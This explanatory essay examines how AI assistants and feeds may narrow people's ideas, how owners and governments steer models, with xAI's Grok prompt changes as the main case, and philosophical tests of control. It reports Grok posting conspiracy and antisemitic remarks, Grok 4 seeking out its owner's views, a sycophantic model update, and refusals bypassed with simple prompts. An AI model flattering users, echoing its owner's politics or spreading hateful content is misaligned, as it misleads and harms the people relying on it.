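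According to Sourati and colleagues, the Indian participants' essays lost references to rituals and shared symbols and became more generic. An Indian writer describing a festival for foreign readers might choose to leave such references out. But if the software leaves them out by default, people have to do extra work to sound like themselves, and those in a hurry may not bother.

This was a small study of two countries, and models have changed since 2024. But Indian writers could all move closer to American writing while staying as different from one another as before, so the concern doesn't depend on a loss of variety within India.

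### Do different models have the same ideas?

Using different AI products may not be enough to keep people's ideas varied, because rival models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. For 79% of these sets of 50, the average similarity was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models produced an identical motto for a self-help page. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

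Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two answers to the same request will share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8.

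Much of the apparent agreement between models therefore came from answering the same question. Not all of it did, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had an LLM label the metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models they tested, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had shared with them. They conclude that the answers form one dominant idea with many rare ones, rather than the two main groups Jiang and colleagues had described. They acknowledge that the answers are still highly concentrated. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 subjects they tried, so other requests probably produce a wider range of ideas.

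Neither team has a reliable figure for how varied people's answers would be. The river is an ancient metaphor, and people might choose it often too, though I would be surprised if four in five did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but set them aside because they suspected that LLMs had written most of them.

The evidence is better for product ideas, where researchers have human ideas to compare with AI's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that AI-generated ideas were less diverse than human ones in all five datasets it examined, though the size of the difference varied enormously. The paper did not compare people who use AI with people who don't. People who use AI can reject its ideas or combine them with their own, so the loss of variety in their final ideas should usually be smaller.

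### Is science narrowing?

Scientific papers are useful for studying convergence outside experiments because they are public and go back decades. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and later appeared in *Nature*. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63% with AI adoption, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%, according to the summary in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026).

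The proposed explanation is that AI draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data. This differs from an assistant suggesting the same idea to everyone. The study covers several generations of AI tools, most of them older than ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about chatbots. Scientists also chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been more productive or working in crowded fields.

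*When AI Meets Science* (2026) found a similar pattern across 46 fields between 1960 and 2024. Research that used AI to collect or analyse data was more concentrated in a few topics than other research.

Studies that focus on LLMs are less worrying. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked for changes in vocabulary, the variety of topics within disciplines and how papers connect to one another. It concluded that the effect of LLMs on research as a whole "remains limited". One reason could be that many papers published since 2022 report on projects that began before then. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that scientists who adopted LLMs for writing cited a wider range of earlier work, including more books and less-cited papers.

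These findings can all be true. A chemist might use an LLM to find obscure papers she would have missed, and still choose the same popular topic as her colleagues because it has the best data. The narrowing seen so far may also not continue as AI becomes more capable. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes theoretical economic models in which moderately capable AI makes familiar questions easier to work on, so scientists pursue more of them, while very capable AI leads scientists to more novel questions.

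### When AI learns from people and people learn from AI

Developers train AI models on people's writing, the models influence what people write next, and developers train later models on some of that new writing. If each stage favours the most common ideas slightly more than the one before, small biases could grow.

Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, distinguish this social process from model collapse, in which models trained on AI output gradually lose the rarer patterns they had learned. Some research suggests that companies can avoid model collapse by keeping human text in the training data when they add AI text. In the social process, if enough people copy a phrase from an assistant into reports and press releases, others will learn it from those documents even if the model never changes.

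*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested part of this loop. The researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" for 53%. The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on those answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

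New participants then did the task, choosing "more sad" about half the time before they saw any of the system's answers. They then did 300 rounds in which they answered first and then saw the system's answer. Their first answers became more biased, averaging 56% "more sad" over those rounds and reaching 61% by the end. When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias didn't grow.

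The system exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If a system can't find a pattern that separates sad sets from happy ones, its best strategy is to guess the more common answer every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". It then called every set sad. When they used correct answers with a 3% bias, the system's bias stayed at 3%. A similar effect may explain how a metaphor that is merely popular among people could become a model's usual answer.

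The experiment used a simple image classifier, not a chatbot, and a task that gave people little chance to think. It ran the loop only once, from people to AI to other people. People's judgements improved when the AI was accurate, so the same mechanism can also help.

### Could beliefs get stuck?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask where such a loop would end if it continued. They define lock-in as a state in which some ideas become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. They worry that people and models count the same evidence repeatedly.

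Suppose 100 people tell an assistant what they think, and the assistant learns from them. When one of them asks for its opinion, it answers with a blend of what they all said. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. The assistant then learns from her increased confidence, although she has no new evidence.

In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, the outcome depends on one product:

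number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI

A weight of 1 means trusting someone's stated belief as much as one's own, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as reliable. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25. Recycled opinions keep only a quarter of their influence each time round the loop, so new evidence outweighs them and everyone eventually reaches the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4. Recycled opinions then gain influence faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes certain of something false. The outcome changes when the product passes 1, which for 100 users means weights of just over 0.1.

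Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group, so having hundreds of millions of users doesn't automatically bring an assistant closer to lock-in. Their result also shows only that the group will settle on a wrong value, not that the value will be far wrong. People in the model never talk to one another or learn that the AI has been learning from them.

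The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 AI-generated characters held opinions on four subjects, including population decline, and repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that summarised their views. On every subject, the characters' opinions converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the same LLM played every character and the researchers instructed it how far to trust the authority.

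Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations on a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models, measuring the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over about a year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downwards when the site switched to updated versions of the models, as the researchers had predicted. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two did so clearly.

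Something else could have changed at the same time, such as what people used each version for. Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence and write that they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The results are a stronger reason to research lock-in further than to believe it is happening.

### What could keep ideas varied

Competition between models helps if they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, suppose the 50 people split evenly between five models that are each right 20% of the time, independently. The chance that at least one person finds the answer rises from 20% to 67%, while the average number who find it stays at ten. If all five models fail on the same problems, the chance stays at 20%.

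Current models seem to lie somewhere between these cases. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many of the 25 models produced them. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that about 22 models would be represented if the models were interchangeable. The actual average was about 8. Using several models therefore probably adds some variety, but less than one might expect from the number of brands.

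Asking for variety also helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five more imaginative prompts, such as telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés. Among the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the most effective prompts. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance, so some of the extra variety may have been in wording rather than ideas. Most people won't write such prompts, though a company could add them to its system prompt for everyone.

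People may also resist sounding like a machine, as podcasters seem to have done when they dropped "delve". Novelists and advertisers have a commercial reason to stand out, and unusual ideas should become more valuable as AI writing becomes more predictable. But a shared idea is harder to spot than a tell-tale word, because someone who gets a plausible business idea from an assistant can't see how many other people got the same one.

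Standardisation is much older than AI. Sourati and colleagues accept that global communication technologies were already reducing the variety of languages and ways of thinking before LLMs. Print and compulsory schooling taught millions of people the same spelling and many of the same facts. Regional dialects declined, but far more people could read one another's work, and they continued to disagree. A common language can help unusual ideas spread.

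Unlike a dictionary, which standardises spelling, an assistant can supply the argument itself. Printing also gave readers access to many rival books. An assistant could do something similar if it leads people to sources they wouldn't have found, as it may have done for the scientists who cited a wider range of work. It is more likely to narrow people's ideas if they all get the same first suggestion and stop there.

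## Who can direct this influence on purpose, and have they done so?

A platform's owner can change what the platform shows or writes, and at least one has clearly done so. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI repeatedly rewrote the instructions of its assistant, Grok, after Musk complained about its answers, and many of the answers moved politically to the right. Governments also influence AI models, including models made abroad, because companies train them on text that includes state media. TikTok's new American owners gained power over its feed, and advertising gives OpenAI a new reason to influence ChatGPT's users, but neither fact shows that anyone has misused either platform.

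### What an owner can change

The means open to an owner differ in how quickly they act and how much outsiders can see.

| Means | How quickly it acts | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking weights | The next time someone opens the feed | Little, unless the company publishes them, as X did in August 2026 |
| System prompt | Within hours | The text, if the company publishes it or the model reveals it |
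| Moderation rules | Within hours or days | Usually the written rules, but seldom how the company applies them |
| Choice of search sources | Within hours | The sources an answer cites, but not the ones the system passed over |
| Advertising | At once | The labelled ads, but not why a particular user got them |
| Written specification | At the next round of training | The document, if it is public, but not how closely training follows it |
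| Training data | Usually months | Almost nothing for most commercial models |

One employee can change an assistant's answers for everyone in an afternoon by rewriting the system prompt. But users notice the odd answers that a clumsy instruction produces, and the prompt may leak. Changing the training data is slower and more expensive, but it leaves no written instruction that anyone could quote as evidence.

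Many companies keep their system prompts private. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba disclosed none for their leading models. A July 2025 edition reports the same of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, but it began only after two scandals.

### How xAI changed Grok's answers

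Grok had been naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, but in February 2025 its answers suddenly became milder. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI admitted that someone had changed the system prompt to protect the two men and blamed an employee who used to work at OpenAI.

On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk has helped to spread. One user had only asked about a baseball player's salary. The remarks stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. More than a day later, xAI announced that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. It promised to publish the prompts, review changes more strictly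 and monitor the answers around the clock, but it didn't disclose who had made the change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Many people suspected Musk because the theory matched his posts, but xAI's account establishes only that someone with access made the change.

Musk's role is much clearer in the changes that summer. When Grok's answer for the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation, he promised to "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (WUSF, 2025).

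The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters then tested the effect of the instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok did not pick a side under a prompt from May. It named the left under the 6 July prompt, which told it to give "politically incorrect" answers. By 11 July, its answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

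The reporters kept the questions the same and changed the instructions, which comes close to an experiment. The results are strong evidence that an owner can deliberately shift an assistant's politics with little effort. The steering was imprecise, though, as about a third of the answers moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

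Instructions can also have unintended results. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI apologised and blamed an update that made Grok copy extremist views from users' posts. The company removed instructions one at a time and traced the problem to a few lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which could lead it to answer hateful posts with hateful replies.

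Willison points out that one of the lines xAI blamed doesn't appear in the company's published history of Grok's prompts. xAI updated that history by hand, so outsiders who relied on it would have missed the line.

Grok 4, which xAI released the day after the antisemitic posts, sometimes followed Musk's views although nobody had told it to. Its system prompt instructed it to look for sources representing all sides, but it would search X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on subjects such as abortion or Israel and the Palestinians. In one answer, 54 of 64 citations referred to his views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

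Grok probably searched for Musk's views because it had learned who owned it. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a question such as "What do you think?" led the model to look for what the company or Musk thought. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok consulted a wider range of sources. xAI then instructed the model to reason independently of Musk and the company.

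### Do models take their makers' side?

A model may favour one party because its owner wanted that, but there are other possible explanations. In a test before the 2026 midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and required them to name one candidate in each. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who led the study, repeated the test on 30 of the races with web search turned off after the news site TechCrunch asked him to. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* and UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* report these results.

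| | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly 500 races, with web search | Democrat in 97% of answers | Republican in 92% of answers |
| 30 races, without web search | Democrat in 24, Republican in 1, no choice in 5 | Democrat in 3, no choice in 27 |

Grok stopped choosing Republicans when it couldn't search, so its preference seems to come mostly from its searches and the results they returned. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers and posts on X in 41%. GPT still chose Democrats without search, which suggests its preference comes from training. But Convovo couldn't fully isolate either model's behaviour. Each request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens (words or parts of words) that the researchers couldn't read or remove.

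The percentages may also overstate the models' preferences. If a model leans only slightly towards one party but must choose a candidate, it may choose that party's nearly every time. The image classifier that learned from people's judgements of faces exaggerated a slight bias in a similar way. The consumer versions of both assistants declined to choose when Convovo asked them the same question, as OpenAI stressed in its reply. However, Parikh could get round the refusals with simple prompts.

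*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) used a less artificial test. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as each model supported. They didn't mention politics or ask for an opinion. In a new conversation, the same model read its own description and rated how positively the writer seemed to view the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers also tagged each person with the causes they had supported or opposed, to compare how favourably models described supporters of causes such as human rights or nationalisation.

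The models' answers varied with both the language of the question and the region where the company was based. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability more than Grok did, while Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. Alibaba's model was more sympathetic to the United States and Europe than Baidu's.

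These differences don't show that owners put their own politics into the models, and Buyl and colleagues say they didn't try to identify the causes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were close to Grok, while Meta's were closer to Google's, which few people would have guessed from the owners' politics. Commercial aims may explain some of the differences, since Alibaba appears to want users abroad while Baidu mainly serves the Chinese market. Each model rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may also come from how models rate text rather than from anything a reader would notice.

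Buyl and colleagues chose to compare models with one another rather than with a neutral position. They argue that neutrality always depends on culture and ideology, and that a government that tried to enforce it could abuse that power.

### How state media reach models made abroad

A government can influence a model without any authority over the company that makes it if enough of the government's writing ends up in the training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues studied this, mainly in China, in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages from about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had either scripted for newspapers or chosen for an official app.

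About 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX shared long passages with these articles. That is 1.64% of the total, but about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from other sites that had repeated the text, so a company that excluded official websites from its training data would still include most of the matching documents.

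Companies rarely disclose what they train on, so Waight and colleagues gave commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included those phrases.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave Llama 2, a small open model, extra training. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web pages. With enough scripted articles, the model went from calling China an autocracy to calling it a democracy. However, Llama 2's original training included little Chinese text, so the model may have been unusually easy to change.

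The pattern in commercial models is consistent with this. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. When the questions were about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions on other subjects. Questions from real users showed the same pattern.

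Waight and colleagues also examined 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of one language's speakers. Models tended to describe the governments of countries with less media freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and these countries may differ in other ways, such as how much independent writing their people can put online.

Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been unintentional, because governments wrote these articles to persuade readers and the articles happened to end up in the models' training data. But a government that learns of this result has a reason to publish more articles, keep them free to read and repeat the same phrases. Models are probably easiest to influence in languages with little other text online. State media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*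 (2026), which covers 118 million state media articles.

Developers can remove some of this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They also filtered Russian-language text on certain topics, because Russian law suppresses opposing views and most of what remains online reflects the state's position. This filtering is also deliberate steering, but the developers explain what they removed and why, so others can object.

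### TikTok's new owners

The US government has used its power to change who controls TikTok's feed. American officials had long warned that China could use the app's algorithm for political interference. In 2024, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business or face a ban. ByteDance now holds just under 20% of the new US company, while Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX hold 15% each, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune (2025), citing a company memo, reported that affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors were due to get another 30.1%.

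TikTok's new US company decides what Americans may post on the app. One of its owners is Oracle, which is run by Larry Ellison, a billionaire ally of Trump (Michigan Public, 2025). *TikTok deal is done; Trump wants praise while users fear MAGA tweaks* reports that some users feared the owners would adjust the feed to favour Trump's movement. The company's ownership explains that fear, but it isn't evidence that the owners have adjusted the feed.

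The company licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and agreed to retrain it on American users' data. The retrained algorithm would use only Americans' behaviour to predict which videos a person is likely to watch. This would change people's feeds even if nobody had a political aim, so users can't infer a political motive from a changed feed alone.

It is also unclear who could change the algorithm on purpose. Vice President JD Vance has said that the joint venture will control it. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* explains that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't change it alone or block updates based on technology that ByteDance still owns. Both accounts could be right, because Oracle is only one of the joint venture's shareholders, and important parts of the agreement aren't public.

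Researchers could repeat the fake-account test from the 2024 campaign and compare the results. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove the new owners caused it, since the news and the videos people post have also changed.

### Advertising beside ChatGPT's answers

MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* reports that in January 2026, OpenAI announced it would test ads in ChatGPT on the free and $8-a-month Go tiers. The ads appear below the answers, and people can avoid them by paying for a more expensive tier or, on the free tier, by accepting fewer messages a day. In May, the company planned to expand the trial to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

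OpenAI's main rule is that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It also promises to label ads and keep them visually separate. BestMediaInfo's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT ads with guardrails* reports that OpenAI selects ads using the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier ads. *Advertising in AI chatbots*, by the advertising industry body NAI, adds that OpenAI's policy rules out political content and keeps ads away from conversations about personal or mental health.

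The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions how users could trust an assistant that its company had trained to earn advertising revenue. This concern is about what OpenAI might do in future, and it isn't evidence that the company has broken its rule. The paper also doubts that the current ChatGPT can reliably recognise sensitive subjects among billions of personal questions.

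Outsiders could check part of that rule. They could ask for advice on running shoes a thousand times on the free tier and a thousand times on a tier without ads, then count how often each advertiser's shoes appear in the answers. But if OpenAI trained one model to favour advertisers and used it on every tier, the comparison would show no difference.

OpenAI could also face a conflict of interest even if it follows its rule exactly and no advertiser ever influences an answer. If it earns money whenever people see ads, it gains when they use ChatGPT more often and for longer, which gives it a reason to prefer versions of the model that keep people talking.

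### What limits an owner, and when the limits fail

People notice crude steering quickly. Users caught Grok's remarks about South Africa within hours, and xAI had to explain itself. Omissions are much harder to notice. The Decoder reports that in April 2025 Grok still avoided repeating its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. Nobody outside xAI could tell whether the company was using some other control or a model update had changed the answers by accident.

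Outside audits work best when the company cooperates or leaves part of its system accessible. The New York Times could rerun old prompts because it had their text and could send questions to the model directly. Auditors who have neither the prompts nor direct access to the model can still compare answers, as Buyl and colleagues did, but they can seldom prove why the answers differ.

Employees can object or speak out, and they often know more than any auditor. But a company can overrule them, as OpenAI did before its sycophantic update of April 2025. xAI blamed each of its first two scandals on an employee who had changed the prompt. If that is true, staff access caused these problems rather than preventing them.

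Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit an owner's power. Whoever runs the model writes the system prompt, so the original company can't quietly change it later. But the effects of training remain. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular training material without damaging the model. Someone who downloads a model to avoid its owner's instructions may therefore still be influenced by the owner's choice of training data.

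People can choose between competing models, which differ enough for the choice to matter. Someone who dislikes Grok's politics can use ChatGPT, for example. But people will only leave over slanted answers if they know the answers are slanted, and those who agree with the slant are the least likely to complain. The same steering would reach far more people if OpenAI did it, because ChatGPT is the most widely used assistant.

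Leaving is also difficult. People who leave a social network lose contact with those who stay. Or suppose a woman has used one assistant for two years, and it remembers her health problems, her job and how she likes her letters written. A rival might give her fairer answers about politics, but she would have to explain everything again. The company can therefore do some things she dislikes without losing her, and more of them as it stores more of her conversations.

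Many people never choose a supplier. They read whatever AI summary their search engine shows them, or use whichever assistant came with their phone. TikTok's US operation changed owners without its users doing anything, and the company promised in a memo that they would have "the same experience as today".

Someone who switches apps may still end up with the same model. Several apps can run on one company's model under different names, so a change to it can reach all of their users at once. The businesses behind those apps may not know what has changed. Convovo was using xAI's service for developers when it found that every request contained text it couldn't read. A company that builds a customer-service assistant on that service would be in the same position.

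## When does influence become control?

No experiment so far has shown a platform reliably steering people towards a chosen end while giving them little chance to notice, refuse or hold anyone to account. But philosophers and legal scholars have proposed other tests of control, some of them much easier to meet. Under one test, the owner of a feed or an assistant can wrong its users without changing what they see. People could also lose influence over their culture and institutions without anyone else gaining control of them.

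### Control by constant adjustment

In *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990), the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze contrasted control with discipline. In the disciplinary societies that Michel Foucault had described, people passed from one closed institution to the next, such as the family, school, barracks and factory, each with its own rules. Deleuze compared these institutions to moulds, and control to a mould that keeps changing shape. Factories already paid bonuses, for example, but corporations went further and kept adjusting each employee's salary through challenges and contests.

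Deleuze borrowed another example from Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where people need an electronic card to leave their home or their street. The card normally opens the barrier, but it may not work on a given day or between certain hours. For Deleuze, the computer that tracks where everyone is matters more than the barrier. Shackell, an information systems researcher at Queensland University of Technology, applies this to smartphones, which people may unlock hundreds of times a day and which adjust to them each time.

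This description fits a ranked feed well, even though it predates the public web. But it gives no way to tell harmful adjustment from helpful. A physiotherapist, for example, also adjusts a patient's exercises every week based on how the last ones went. Deleuze accepted that a neighbourhood clinic could bring new freedom compared with a hospital and still contribute to control as harsh as confinement.

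Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of business, describes an economy she calls surveillance capitalism, in which companies turn records of people's behaviour into predictions and sell them. Predictions are worth more when they come true, so the companies gain by pushing people towards the predicted behaviour. Yeung (2017) reports in *‘Hypernudge’* that Zuboff thinks power in this economy comes from owning the "means of behavioural modification", much as it once came from owning factories. The profit motive explains why companies want to change what people do, but it doesn't show how far they succeed. It also can't mark the point where influence becomes control, because shops have the same motive when they pay for posters.

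Yeung, a legal scholar, describes the mechanism in more detail, starting from the "nudge", a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. A cafeteria that puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake is nudging its customers. A speed hump is a blunter nudge, because it slows an ambulance as much as a reckless driver. Google Maps is more flexible. A driver can ignore a turn it suggests, and it will use live traffic data to work out a new route from where she is.

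Yeung calls this kind of personal, constantly updated nudge a hypernudge. It adjusts to what the person does and to trends across all users, and it sends data back to the company for other purposes. Facebook can also affect millions of people at once with one change, whereas a speed hump affects only a car or two at a time.

But the driver chose her own destination, and the hypernudge helps her reach it. Yeung worries mainly about systems that serve the company's goals instead, and she doubts that asking for users' consent would solve the problem. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one encounters would take 244 hours a year. She also imagines Facebook announcing that its algorithm encourages users to favour the candidates Facebook prefers. Anyone who read the notice and stayed might count as having consented, but hardly anyone would read it.

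### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) offer a narrower test in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision.

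Persuasion and coercion both fall outside this definition because they are open. A friend who gives reasons and a robber who demands money both make it obvious what they want. Susser and colleagues also exclude some nudges, such as nutrition labels, because they give people information to think about. They think the cafeteria's arrangement of food is plausibly manipulative because it influences customers without their awareness. They add that manipulation can still be justified if it does enough good.

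Under this definition, a feed that learns to provoke people because angry replies raise its score isn't manipulating anyone unless somebody intends it to. That seems right if the company doesn't know what its algorithm has learned. The definition is harder to defend when the company does know, as X did according to its former head of product, and leaves the system running.

Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy, people's capacity to decide for themselves how to live. *Autonomy and online manipulation* objects that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. Suppose a woman has wanted to stop smoking for years, and an app secretly times its messages to play on her fear of embarrassment. She stops, finds out what the app did, and is glad. She was manipulated, but she is arguably living more by her own values than before.

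If this objection is right, researchers who discover a hidden influence still have to find out whether it reduced people's autonomy. They could explain the influence to the people affected and ask whether they stand by their decisions. The autocomplete experiments came close to this test. Telling writers afterwards that the suggestions had been biased didn't move their opinions back. That could mean the writers endorsed their new opinions on reflection, or that they were unable to undo a change they hadn't noticed.

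### Power that nobody has used

For the philosopher Philip Pettit, one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's life as he pleases and nothing checks him. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, even if the master never gives an order, because the master could change his mind at any time.

Suppose two companies run assistants that give identical answers. One can rewrite its assistant's instructions whenever it likes, while the other must publish every change, and an independent board can reverse it. An experiment comparing their users would show no difference, but only the first company dominates its users. Experiments therefore can't settle whether a platform dominates people, because that depends on rules, contracts and how easily people can leave.

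The sociologist A. Aneesh coined the word "algocracy" for rule by algorithm, in which software governs people by fixing what they are able to do. A tax inspector can fine someone for leaving a box blank, but an online form can stop them from continuing until they fill it in. In IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, the philosopher John Danaher compares his account of the threat from algocracy with Yeung's and finds that they reach much the same conclusion, that government by algorithm can threaten people's agency.

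In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) asks when such power would be acceptable. He calls social networks, search engines and AI assistants algorithmic intermediaries, and argues that their scale is new. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, he said in a lecture that "never before have so many people been subject to so much private authority".

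Lazar would keep this power, because somebody has to decide how a feed ranks its posts. He thinks it is justified if it serves good ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to people with the authority to use it. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, infers from this that good aims are not enough. A platform that pushed hostile posts down everyone's feed might make people a little warmer towards their opponents, as the experiment on X did, but it would still have to show who had authorised it to adjust their feelings.

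Newspaper editors never had that kind of authorisation either. Most people accepted their power because each editor controlled only one newspaper and readers could choose another. The demand for authorisation is therefore most convincing where a platform has few rivals or is hard to leave.

### A feed, a writing aid and an adviser

The tests can give different results for the same system. The table applies them to a default ranked feed, a deliberately biased autocomplete, and an assistant that a person trusts and asks for advice. The writers didn't judge these cases, and some of the results are debatable.

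| Test | Default feed | Biased autocomplete | Trusted assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it keep adjusting to each person? (Deleuze) | Yes | Only to what they are typing | Yes, especially if it has a memory |
| Does its owner profit by changing behaviour? (Zuboff) | Yes, if it sells advertising | Not in the experiments | Perhaps, through advertising or repeat use |
| Does it use live data to nudge people towards its owner's goal? (Yeung) | Yes | Partly | Only if the owner has such a goal |
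| Does someone intend a hidden influence that exploits a weakness? (Susser and colleagues) | Not usually | Yes | Not usually |
| Could its owner interfere at will? (Pettit) | Yes, unless something checks the owner | Yes, unless something checks the owner | Yes, unless something checks the owner |

X wants people to keep reading and replying to posts in its ranked feed, and nobody at the company needs to care about their politics. The feed still moved some political opinions modestly to the right. Users can see that it ranks posts, but not why it chose a particular one. They can quickly switch to a chronological feed, but they will still be following the accounts they started to follow while using the ranked one. It is hard to hold anyone accountable for the political effect, because the people who set the ranking weights can truthfully say they were aiming at something else.

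Somebody did choose the conclusion that the biased autocomplete promoted, and few people noticed. This is manipulation by Susser and colleagues' test if a tendency to be swayed by arguments that appear mid-sentence counts as a weakness. But the writer can turn the suggestions off, and they can influence her opinions only on subjects she writes about. The autocomplete would come closer to control if her employer required her to use it and nobody outside the company that made it could inspect the suggestions.

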